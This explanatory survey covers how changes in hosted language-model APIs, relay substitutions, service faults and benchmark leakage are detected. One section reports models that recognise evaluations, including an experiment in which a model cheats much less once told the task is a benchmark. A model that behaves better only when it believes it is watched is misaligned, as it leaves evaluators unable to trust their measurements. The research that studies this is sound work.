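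Chauvin and colleagues also built TinyChange, a benchmark of deliberately altered models that serve as graded positive controls. It makes 58 variants of a model by training it on 1 to 512 extra examples, adding random noise to its weights, or deleting some weights. They applied it to five open models and, as a zero check, compared samples from the same unaltered model with each other. They also mixed the test prompts with other traffic to reproduce batch effects.

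The results below use the AUC, roughly the chance that a test gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. The costs assume hourly testing at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
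| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap considerably, so log-probability tracking's overall advantage over the algebra test is uncertain, but the difference in cost, a factor of about 2,400, is clear. Log-probability tracking was also much more sensitive to some kinds of change. It could reliably detect the deletion of 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra test needed about 6% and Model Equality Testing about half.

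The method's main limitation is that it needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. It can also miss changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

A test that runs every hour with a 5% false-alarm risk would produce about 440 false alarms a year for each endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule when they monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the next 24. Each set covers a full day, so the daily traffic cycle should affect both sets about equally. The researchers reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

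They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, even though their weights are public and users might expect hosts to serve them unchanged.

The real number of changes was probably higher. An S of 1.0 means that the candidates' probabilities typically moved by a factor of about 2.7. The rule would have missed the change in the worked example, no matter how many replies confirmed it, and many of the small changes in TinyChange. It could also miss a slow drift, because it only compares one day with the next.

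No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the candidate tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests that only the way the software converts tokens to text had changed.

### Tests that need only the text

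Near-ties between tokens make a model's answers harder to repeat, but they are useful for detecting change. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for "border inputs", prompts at which two tokens are so nearly tied that both appear when the prompt is repeated at temperature zero. A tiny change in the model can cause only one of them to appear. LiveNerf's panel of uncertain questions relies on a similar effect.

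The method sends each of five such prompts three times. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives three identical replies to a prompt a quarter of the time. It gives three identical replies to every one of the five prompts about once in a thousand tests, so that result would be strong evidence of a change.

On a larger version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best text-only alternative reached 0.61 at the same price. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched, a far larger share than return log-probabilities. In a separate 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, they detected eight lasting changes. Together's public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

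Border inputs are specific to a model, so a tester may have to find new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that avoids this by using the same prompts for every model. Each test takes 800 short requests. The system converts the replies to lists of numbers that represent their content, compares them with a stored baseline, and accumulates evidence across tests.

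In positive controls, the researchers changed the model, its precision or its serving software, and the next test detected each change. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 tests to detect. In December 2025 the system reported a change at Parasail, a hosting company, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, although the known cause was the hardware rather than the model.

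### Auditing relays

A relay resells access to other companies' models and can profit by secretly substituting a cheaper one. The test here uses the official API as its reference, so it also works for models whose weights are not public.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that works because models favour different answers when told to pick a letter, number or colour. The audit sends five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint, usually the official API. The researchers tested 16 models, including all 240 substitutions of one for another. For the four models they studied most closely, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

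The same data can reveal a relay that substitutes another model only some of the time. If the real model picks "7" in 60% of its answers, the substitute in 20%, and the relay in 50%, then (60 − 50) ÷ (60 − 20), or a quarter, of the relay's answers come from the substitute. In simulations of an even mixture, the full method's estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points.

*KBF* (2026) instead tests a model with questions at the edge of its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions that its researchers considered economically relevant, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of the correct model. With so few tests, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

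A relay can also fail an audit while serving the right model. Miao and colleagues tried 26 changes to the instructions and settings. Telling DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase made it fail at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more robust to minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, and passed at least 69% of the time. A dishonest relay might pass by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the real model.

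### What each reference cancels

Testers of APIs have four main choices of reference arm:

| Reference arm | What cancels | What could still cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy of published weights | Prompts, requested settings and the ordinary randomness of answers | Altered weights, precision, hardware, serving software or hidden instructions |
| Same API on an earlier date | All of these, and the provider's usual hardware, software and instructions | Any change to the model or the serving system since then, and differences in load or date |
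| Official API on the same day | The date, and official updates that the relay passes on | A substitute model, or the relay's own instructions and settings |
| Other hosts of the same model at the same time | The date, and any change that all the hosts make together | A change at one host, whatever its cause |

Testers can compare an API with a local copy of the model only if the model is open. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also requires such a copy. The comparison can show that a host differs from the published model today, but not when the difference began. Running the same frozen copy on both test dates would help expose drift in the test software, but not in the provider's hardware.

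A stored sample from the API has the opposite weakness. It includes the provider's normal peculiarities, so they don't cause false alarms, but it can't distinguish new weights from a new chip. Stored samples also go out of date. If the official provider updates a model, a relay that correctly serves the new version may fail a comparison with last month's answers. Repeating the 250 requests on the official API the same day would prevent this for a few cents.

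Leshin and colleagues use the last option in the table, comparing each host with the pooled answers of the others over the same period. If the hosts install an update one by one, each may look like an outlier in turn.

### A difference is not a decline

None of these statistics measures quality. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the gap in their accuracy on programming problems, and found that MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. In some pairs, the answers were very different but both endpoints got fewer than 10% of the problems right, because wrong answers can differ from each other. The statistics also don't indicate whether a model got better or worse, so repairing a fault can set off the same alarm as introducing one.

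Finding no change in the log-probabilities doesn't show that quality has held up. A fault that affects only long chains of reasoning might not alter the first token after the prompt "x". Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend log-probability tracking as a cheap first check, followed by a fuller investigation if it detects a change. To learn whether the answers got worse, the investigator needs accuracy scores from before the change.

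## Claude's service faults of 2025 and 2026: tests and users on different paths

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse, but Anthropic's existing accuracy scores did not show the problem. The company eventually found three faults in the systems that serve its models. Users of Claude Code complained again in March 2026, and Anthropic traced those complaints to three changes in the product. In both cases, the company's tests ran under different conditions from its users' requests.

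### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes the faults. The first began on 5 August and misdirected some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the share began to rise. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

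The second fault was a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August, these servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault lasted until 28 August for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

The third fault dates back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. Different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, then replaced it on 26 August 2025 with a proper fix for the precision problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. Because of this bug, a shortcut for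 finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug's behaviour also changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and suspects that it also affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 traffic.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, listed only two faults on 9 September, both resolved. The company was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault. Anthropic published its full account, which described three faults, on 17 September.

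### Why the average hardly moved

When a fault reaches only some requests, the average score falls by

fall in the average = share of requests affected × loss on each affected request

Anthropic did not publish the loss on a misrouted request. Suppose it was 50 points, and that the model normally gets 80% of test questions right. The last column below gives the number of independent answers needed to detect the fall reliably:

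| Period | Share misrouted | Fall in the average | Answers needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 August | 0.8% | 0.4 points | about 158,000 |
| Worst hour, 31 August | 16% | 8 points | about 440 |

A fall of 0.4 points is far smaller than the variation between single runs of an unchanged model, which Bjarnason and colleagues found can be 2.2 to 6.0 points. The fall of 8 points exceeds even LiveNerf's minimum detectable effect of 6.6 points, but someone could have detected it only if they happened to collect several hundred answers in that hour.

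Misrouting may have lowered scores by well under 50 points per affected request. Anthropic says its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If misrouting lowered scores by 10 points per affected request, the average across all requests would have fallen by less than a tenth of a point in early August and by 1.6 points in the worst hour.

Some of the tests may also never have reached the wrong servers. If a test goes straight to correctly configured servers, none of its requests are affected, and adding more questions doesn't help. Anthropic later promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one. The company also releases changes to small canary groups first, but those groups did not reveal the faults either.

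### Sticky routing

The average also did not show how unevenly the first fault affected users. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so after the wrong server had answered one message, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too.

If 1,000 users each send 50 messages and 0.8% of all messages go to the wrong server, the result is 400 bad answers. If each message had an independent chance of going astray, about a third of users would get at least one bad answer, and few if any would get more than three. If routing were completely sticky, eight users would get only bad answers and the other 992 would get none. The average score would be the same in both cases.

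About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and some were affected much more severely. Public complaints were confusing because badly affected users and users with no trouble were describing the same model on the same day.

Stickiness also affects testers. If routing is fully sticky, someone who asks 100 questions in one conversation has a 0.8% chance of reaching the wrong server, while someone who asks them in 100 separate conversations has a 55% chance of reaching it at least once.

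Counting bad conversations would have been more sensitive than averaging scores. Suppose a tester holds 1,000 conversations of 20 equally hard questions each. On a healthy server, where the model gets 80% right, about three conversations would have ten or fewer right answers by chance. If 0.8% of conversations are stuck on a server where accuracy is 30%, the expected number rises to about ten. If the tester already knows the normal count, this test would detect the fault about 95% of the time. It uses 20,000 answers, an eighth of the number needed in each arm to detect the fault by comparing average scores.

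Unexpected characters were a better signal of the corrupted output than accuracy was. Thai characters almost never belong in an answer to an English question, so even a handful among thousands of answers would be suspicious. Anthropic has since added a check for such characters to its release process.

### Which reference would have helped

An outside evaluator monitoring Sonnet 4 that summer could have used one of three kinds of reference arm: a stored baseline, an older Claude model on the same service, or Sonnet 4 on another company's cloud. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI both offered Claude, and misrouting was much rarer there. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic says the other two faults did not affect either platform.

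The table shows what each comparison would have revealed, leaving aside whether the effect was large enough to detect. It includes Opus 4 as well as the older Haiku 3.5, because the two had different faults:

| Reference for Sonnet 4 | Misrouting | Corrupted output | Compiler bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score from July | Visible | Visible | Visible, if Sonnet 4 had it |
| Haiku 3.5 on Anthropic's service | Visible | Visible | Sonnet 4 may seem to improve |
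| Opus 4 on Anthropic's service | Visible | Cancels until 28 August, then visible | Visible, if Sonnet 4 had it |
| Sonnet 4 on Bedrock or Vertex AI | Almost fully visible | Visible | Visible, if Sonnet 4 had it |

The stored baseline does well because comparing against it cancels none of the faults. For the same reason, it can't separate them from anything else that changed after July, such as the evaluator's own software. A baseline from mid-August would already have included the first fault at its early level, so the comparison would have shown only the later increase.

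Haiku 3.5 is an unreliable reference because it had the compiler bug. Its score could have fallen while Sonnet 4's stayed level, and the difference would then have looked like an improvement in Sonnet 4. Fukushima's water-level gauge also gave false readings because its reference changed.

An older model used as the reference may have the same fault as the deployed model. The output corruption began and ended on the same dates for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, so an evaluator who used Opus 4 as the reference for Opus 4.1 would have seen no change, as long as the fault hurt both models equally. If the deployed model had been Sonnet 4, the fault would have cancelled out only until 28 August, when Anthropic had fixed Opus 4 but not yet Sonnet 4. The difference between the two models' results would then have shown a sudden decline in Sonnet 4, three days after the fault began.

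The same model on another cloud was the best single reference for these three faults. If each misrouted request lost 50 points, Bedrock's own misrouting would have lowered the reference score by at most 0.09 points, so the difference between the scores would have shown nearly all of the 8-point fall in the worst hour. But Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and the clouds may never give exactly equal scores. Subtracting the gap measured in July would remove a constant difference, but not one that changed when a cloud altered its hardware. Comparing clouds would also miss any change to the weights that Anthropic makes everywhere at once.

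Using two references can help locate a fault. If Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's service falls relative to Bedrock but not relative to Opus 4, the cause is probably something the two models share on that service, as in the first days of the corrupted output. If it falls relative to both, the cause is probably specific to Sonnet 4 on that service, as with the misrouting.

None of these references solves the problem of dilution. In mid-August, Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's service would have differed from the same model on Bedrock by about 0.3 points, and measuring the Bedrock model would have added noise.

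### Claude Code in spring 2026

The faults of 2026 were in Claude Code and two related products, not in the models or the servers that run them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Active | Conditions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | User kept the default | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
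| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Session had been idle for over an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Session used the new prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, lowering Opus 4.6's default effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default, and many complained. The tests had measured the effect on quality correctly, as far as anyone can tell, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind.

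The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can refer back to its reasons for each edit. It also caches the processed conversation, so that the next request takes less computation. After an hour's pause, the cache has expired and the whole conversation must be processed again. To reduce that work, engineers meant to delete old reasoning once after such a pause. Instead, the program deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic believes the constant deletions also made the cache useless, which would explain why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

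The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool uses, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, and released it on the same day as that model. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no decline.

The changes overlapped for part of the spring and affected different users, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. None of them was active for a few days in mid-April, so an evaluator who compared those days with February would have found nothing wrong.

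### What Anthropic's staff did not see

The caching bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's own daily use of Claude Code, partly because only an hour's pause could trigger it. A benchmark task that runs without a break can't trigger the bug, however many times the evaluator repeats it.

Many staff also used a build meant for testing new features instead of the public one. A message-queuing experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displays the model's thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

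This was an extreme case of unequal exposure, because the bug reached users who returned to old sessions but barely reached testers. Comparing old and new versions inside the company would not have helped, because the same experiments would have hidden the bug in the new version.

The API was a more useful reference because it gave access to the same models without Claude Code's defaults, system prompt and handling of old conversations. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API was unaffected. A fault in the weights or the servers that run them should have appeared in both the API and Claude Code, so a problem in Claude Code alone suggested that the fault was in the product.

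For the same reason, outsiders who monitored only the API in March and April would have found no change. In August 2025, they would have been testing the service that had the faults. A tracker such as LiveNerf, which sends its questions through Claude Code, would have been affected by the length limits, but it would have triggered the caching bug only if its developer had included a long pause.

Users' own records did contain the relevant conditions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had begun doing less research before editing files and that its reasoning had become shallower. The audit used a stored baseline for comparison but didn't hold the users' tasks constant. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit,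 but the symptoms match the causes Anthropic identified.

### The 3% drop

During the investigation, Anthropic's engineers tested the system prompt again with a wider set of evaluations, removing one line at a time to measure each line's effect. On one of these evaluations, the length limits lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the limits in its next release.

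This comparison worked because both arms used the same model and differed in one line. Two more obvious comparisons would have been misleading. Comparing Claude Code scores from before and after 16 April would have mixed the effect of the length limits with the effect of Opus 4.7's arrival. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 on the same day would have hidden the effect, since the instruction hurt both models about equally.

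Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue to test the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the model less intelligent will get a longer trial period and a gradual release. A gradual release also keeps the old version running as a concurrent reference, but the comparison would reveal a bug like the caching fault only if the company measured sessions that had been idle.

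### Limits on the test computer

In agentic tests, where a model works through a task on a computer, the same computer settings can affect two models differently. Anthropic gives the example of a Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science software, while others write the mathematics themselves. The first approach works if the computer has plenty of memory, but with little memory it fails during the installation, before the AI model has written any of its solution.

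The 6-point effect of computing resources in Anthropic's experiment therefore had two parts. Tripling the limits from the recommended amounts cut crashes and similar errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but barely changed the scores. Removing the limits reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because the extra resources helped the model solve tasks it would otherwise have failed. Other Claude models also gained, but by different amounts, so subtracting one model's score from another's would not have cancelled the effect.

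In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test settings are known and matched. For tasks like the statistical one, the limits also have to be loose enough that they seldom decide the result.

The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now allows eight hours, and leading models rarely or never run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception, as it sometimes reached the time or output-length limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

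### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance. The verdicts also depended on which model wrote the real-use transcript, and those by Claude Opus 4.5 looked more like real use to every judge. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the model under test.

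Recognising a test does not have to change a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this had only modest effects on what it did. Evidence of a larger effect comes from peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, an experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

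| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 |
| Gap between the models | 23 points | 46 points | +23 |

Comparing the two versions with the line in place would have shown twice as much improvement in honesty as comparing them without it. Both models received the same prompt, but only the newer one responded strongly to it. A concurrent reference can't remove this error, because the update changed the model's response to being tested along with its tendency to cheat. The result, which peralice calls very tentative, comes from a couple of days' work with an unusually blatant cue.

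Cues that a conversation is a test are usually subtler, but they are common. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts in each category of traditional tests and 5.38% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It labelled replayed real conversations as tests about as often as live traffic.

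Replaying a coding agent's conversation also requires believable tool results, but the original files and services may no longer be available. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to simulate those results, then asked a third model to pick the real transcript from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first, the third model picked the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, the matching version of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services.

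## Old and new questions given to the same model: leaked and ageing benchmarks

A model can score well on a test because its training data contained the questions, which researchers call leakage or contamination. Developers train models on text from the internet, and most benchmarks are on the internet too. To look for leakage, researchers give one model a published set of questions and a newly written set, then compare the scores. A general decline in the model lowers both scores, so it largely cancels out in the comparison. The difference shows how much the model gains from familiarity with the published set, but only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

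### Writing 1,205 new arithmetic problems

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. By mid-2024 the best models reportedly got over 95% right, and many researchers suspected leakage. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a matching set called GSM1k, which cost the data company Scale AI about $180,000.

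The people who wrote the new problems did not use AI. Each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of solution steps, so that both sets would have the same mix of short and long problems. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale discarded it if the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this and a further quality check. These tended to have slightly larger answers than the GSM8K problems, and language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers dropped another 170 to make the answer sizes in the two sets match.

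People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people also solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the new set was about as hard as the old one, or perhaps slightly easier. But with so few people, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 problems, so the result is also compatible with people solving a tenth fewer problems from GSM1k than from GSM8K.

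### Which models did worse on the new problems

The results varied widely between models:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |
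| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 |

Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. The two sets have no questions in common, so pairing can't reduce the noise, and the standard error of each gap is about 1.6 points for a model scoring 80%. By the usual two-sided 5% criterion, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k and two did significantly better. Chance alone would produce one or two of each. (The paper calls its p-values two-tailed, but they are one-tailed, which would add five models to the 17.)

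To test whether memorisation explained the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to GSM8K's test questions, since models usually give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. The rank correlation between this probability and the gap was 0.36, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ranks. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, but the other statistics fit a squared correlation of about 0.13.) Better language models also give higher probabilities to well-written text in general. Subtracting the probability each model gives to GSM1k's questions would have removed most of that effect.

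Some models didn't fit the pattern. The Llemma models had hardly any gap, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. A version of Mistral 7B trained to reason in steps had a gap of 7.2 points but gave GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or released whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also cautions that the gaps alone can't distinguish leakage from other explanations.

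Leakage can also leave almost no gap. If a model has memorised a share m of the published answers and gets a share p of unfamiliar questions right, then

gap = m × (1 − p)

A model that has memorised 20% of the answers gains 10 points if it would otherwise score 50%, but only 1.4 points if it would otherwise score 93%. The test could not reliably detect a gain that small, so GPT-4o's result is consistent with substantial leakage. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that strong models had seen GSM8K but could also solve new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and they doubt that the company kept the questions from only its largest model.

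### When the new questions are harder

If the new questions are harder than the old ones, a model will do worse on them even without leakage. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) produced new questions with less effort by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates, then changing the names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. Most of the 25 models it tested did worse on the variants, which it took as evidence of limits in the models' reasoning.

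*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of these models with a method that treats variants of the same problem as related. Only eight showed a significant change. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and this difference explained half of the remaining significant cases. Zhang and colleagues had guarded against a similar problem by matching the sizes of the answers.

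Comparing one year's test with the next is riskier still. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that some training methods improved models' scores on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, but the gains did not carry over to the 2025 problems. The paper attributes this to overfitting, in which models adapt too closely to familiar problems. But it also calls the 2025 problems harder, which could explain some of the difference.

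*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposes a strict standard for the two sets. If there has been no leakage, someone who sees only the text of a question should do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. Randomly splitting a pool of questions before training meets this standard exactly, but only the model's developer can do that. A specially written set such as GSM1k meets it approximately. Sets from different years generally fail because their topics and vocabulary differ.

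Braun looks for memorisation in a model's internal activity and subtracts a baseline to correct for differences in wording. On real models, the baseline was noisier than the random variation Braun tested the result against. Allowing for this extra noise raised the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

### Two models and two sets of questions

An older model can help separate leakage from difficulty if its training ended before anyone published the old questions. Here is an invented example:

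| | Old questions | New questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 47% | 3 points |
| New model | 80% | 69% | 11 points |
| Improvement | 30 points | 22 points | 8 points |

The old model can't have memorised either set, so its 3-point gap measures the difference in difficulty. Subtracting that from the new model's 11-point gap leaves 8 points attributable to leakage. Statisticians call this difference between differences an interaction. The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. If it lowers them equally in log-odds instead, the estimate is 9 points.

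Subtracting the old model's score doesn't remove the effect of leakage when the comparison uses only the old questions. The new model leads by 30 points on those questions, and 8 of these points come from leakage. The old model gained nothing from the leak, so all 8 points stay in the difference and look like extra ability. Rerunning the frozen old model every month doesn't help, because its score stays the same however widely the questions spread.

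The interaction includes any advantage on the old questions that the new model has and the old model lacks, so it can't separate the effect of memorised answers from that of practice on similar problems. It can also underestimate leakage. For example, if the new questions contain larger numbers and the old model is worse at arithmetic, the old model's gap will be too large, and subtracting it will remove some of the leakage.

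In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) applied this design to part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They wrote new questions by hand and checked that people and a trained classifier could not tell them from the originals. They also gave both sets to three older models, whose scores differed by only 1.2 to 3.3 points between sets, though the margins of error were as large as 8 points. Some of the 20 newer models scored as much as 16 points higher on the published questions. A gap that large is hard to attribute to a difference in difficulty, but a 5-point gap would be within the margin of error of the comparison on older models.

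Old models are often too weak to show whether old and new questions are equally difficult. Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-2 XL, which got 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k right. Those scores are so close to zero that they are almost useless for comparing difficulty. Pythia-12B, whose training data dates from 2020, scored 3.6% and 2.5%. That difference may be due to chance, but the same change in log-odds would lower an 80% score by nearly 7 percentage points.

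A current model with a similar score and no sign of leakage can be a better reference. Claude 3 Opus and Phi-3 Mini had almost the same score on GSM8K. On GSM1k, Claude scored 2.2 points higher than it had on GSM8K and Phi scored 4.0 points lower, so their changes differ by 6.2 points. This comparison works even if one set is harder, as long as the difference in difficulty affects both models equally. If GSM8K had leaked to Claude too, the effect common to both models would cancel, and the 6.2 points would understate the effect on Phi.

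A widening gap between scores on old and new questions can also reveal an unannounced update. A model with fixed weights can't memorise new questions, so if the gap grows between two dates while the model's name stays the same, the provider has probably retrained the model or given it a search tool.

### Faulty tests on SWE-bench Verified

A faulty answer key, unlike leakage, affects old models as well as new ones. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, each model loses about a twentieth of its score, as with random harness crashes, so subtraction removes only part of the error. A harness change can affect both models only if the evaluator reruns the old one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a major upgrade to the organisation's harness in February 2026, so scores from before then are a poor reference for later ones.

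Leakage can cause a shared fault to have unequal effects, as happened on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark contains 500 repair tasks from public software projects. A model sees a description of the problem and the existing code, but not the tests used to check its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

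Software engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that was missing from the task description, and others checked for features the description didn't include. If all 82 tasks are impossible without inside knowledge and the rest of the benchmark is sound, a model can legitimately score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

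A model trained on the original repair may be able to supply a requirement missing from the task description. One task needs an "edit_only" setting that its description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task included the fact that the setting was introduced around version 4.1 of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, or 6.2% of the benchmark. That is slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best score over the previous six months. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of these tasks earlier models had already solved, so the two figures may be unrelated.

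OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced some of the original fixes or exact details from the task descriptions. In one case, Gemini was given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence of leakage, but it doesn't show how much the leakage raised each model's score. To estimate that, OpenAI would have needed a matching set of new tasks. The company now recommends SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks.

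In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) try to equalise models' familiarity with a benchmark, instead of eliminating it, by giving every model the same training for that benchmark before testing. This makes the comparison fairer, but it measures what a model could do after the extra training, not how the deployed version behaves. Outsiders also usually can't retrain a company's model.

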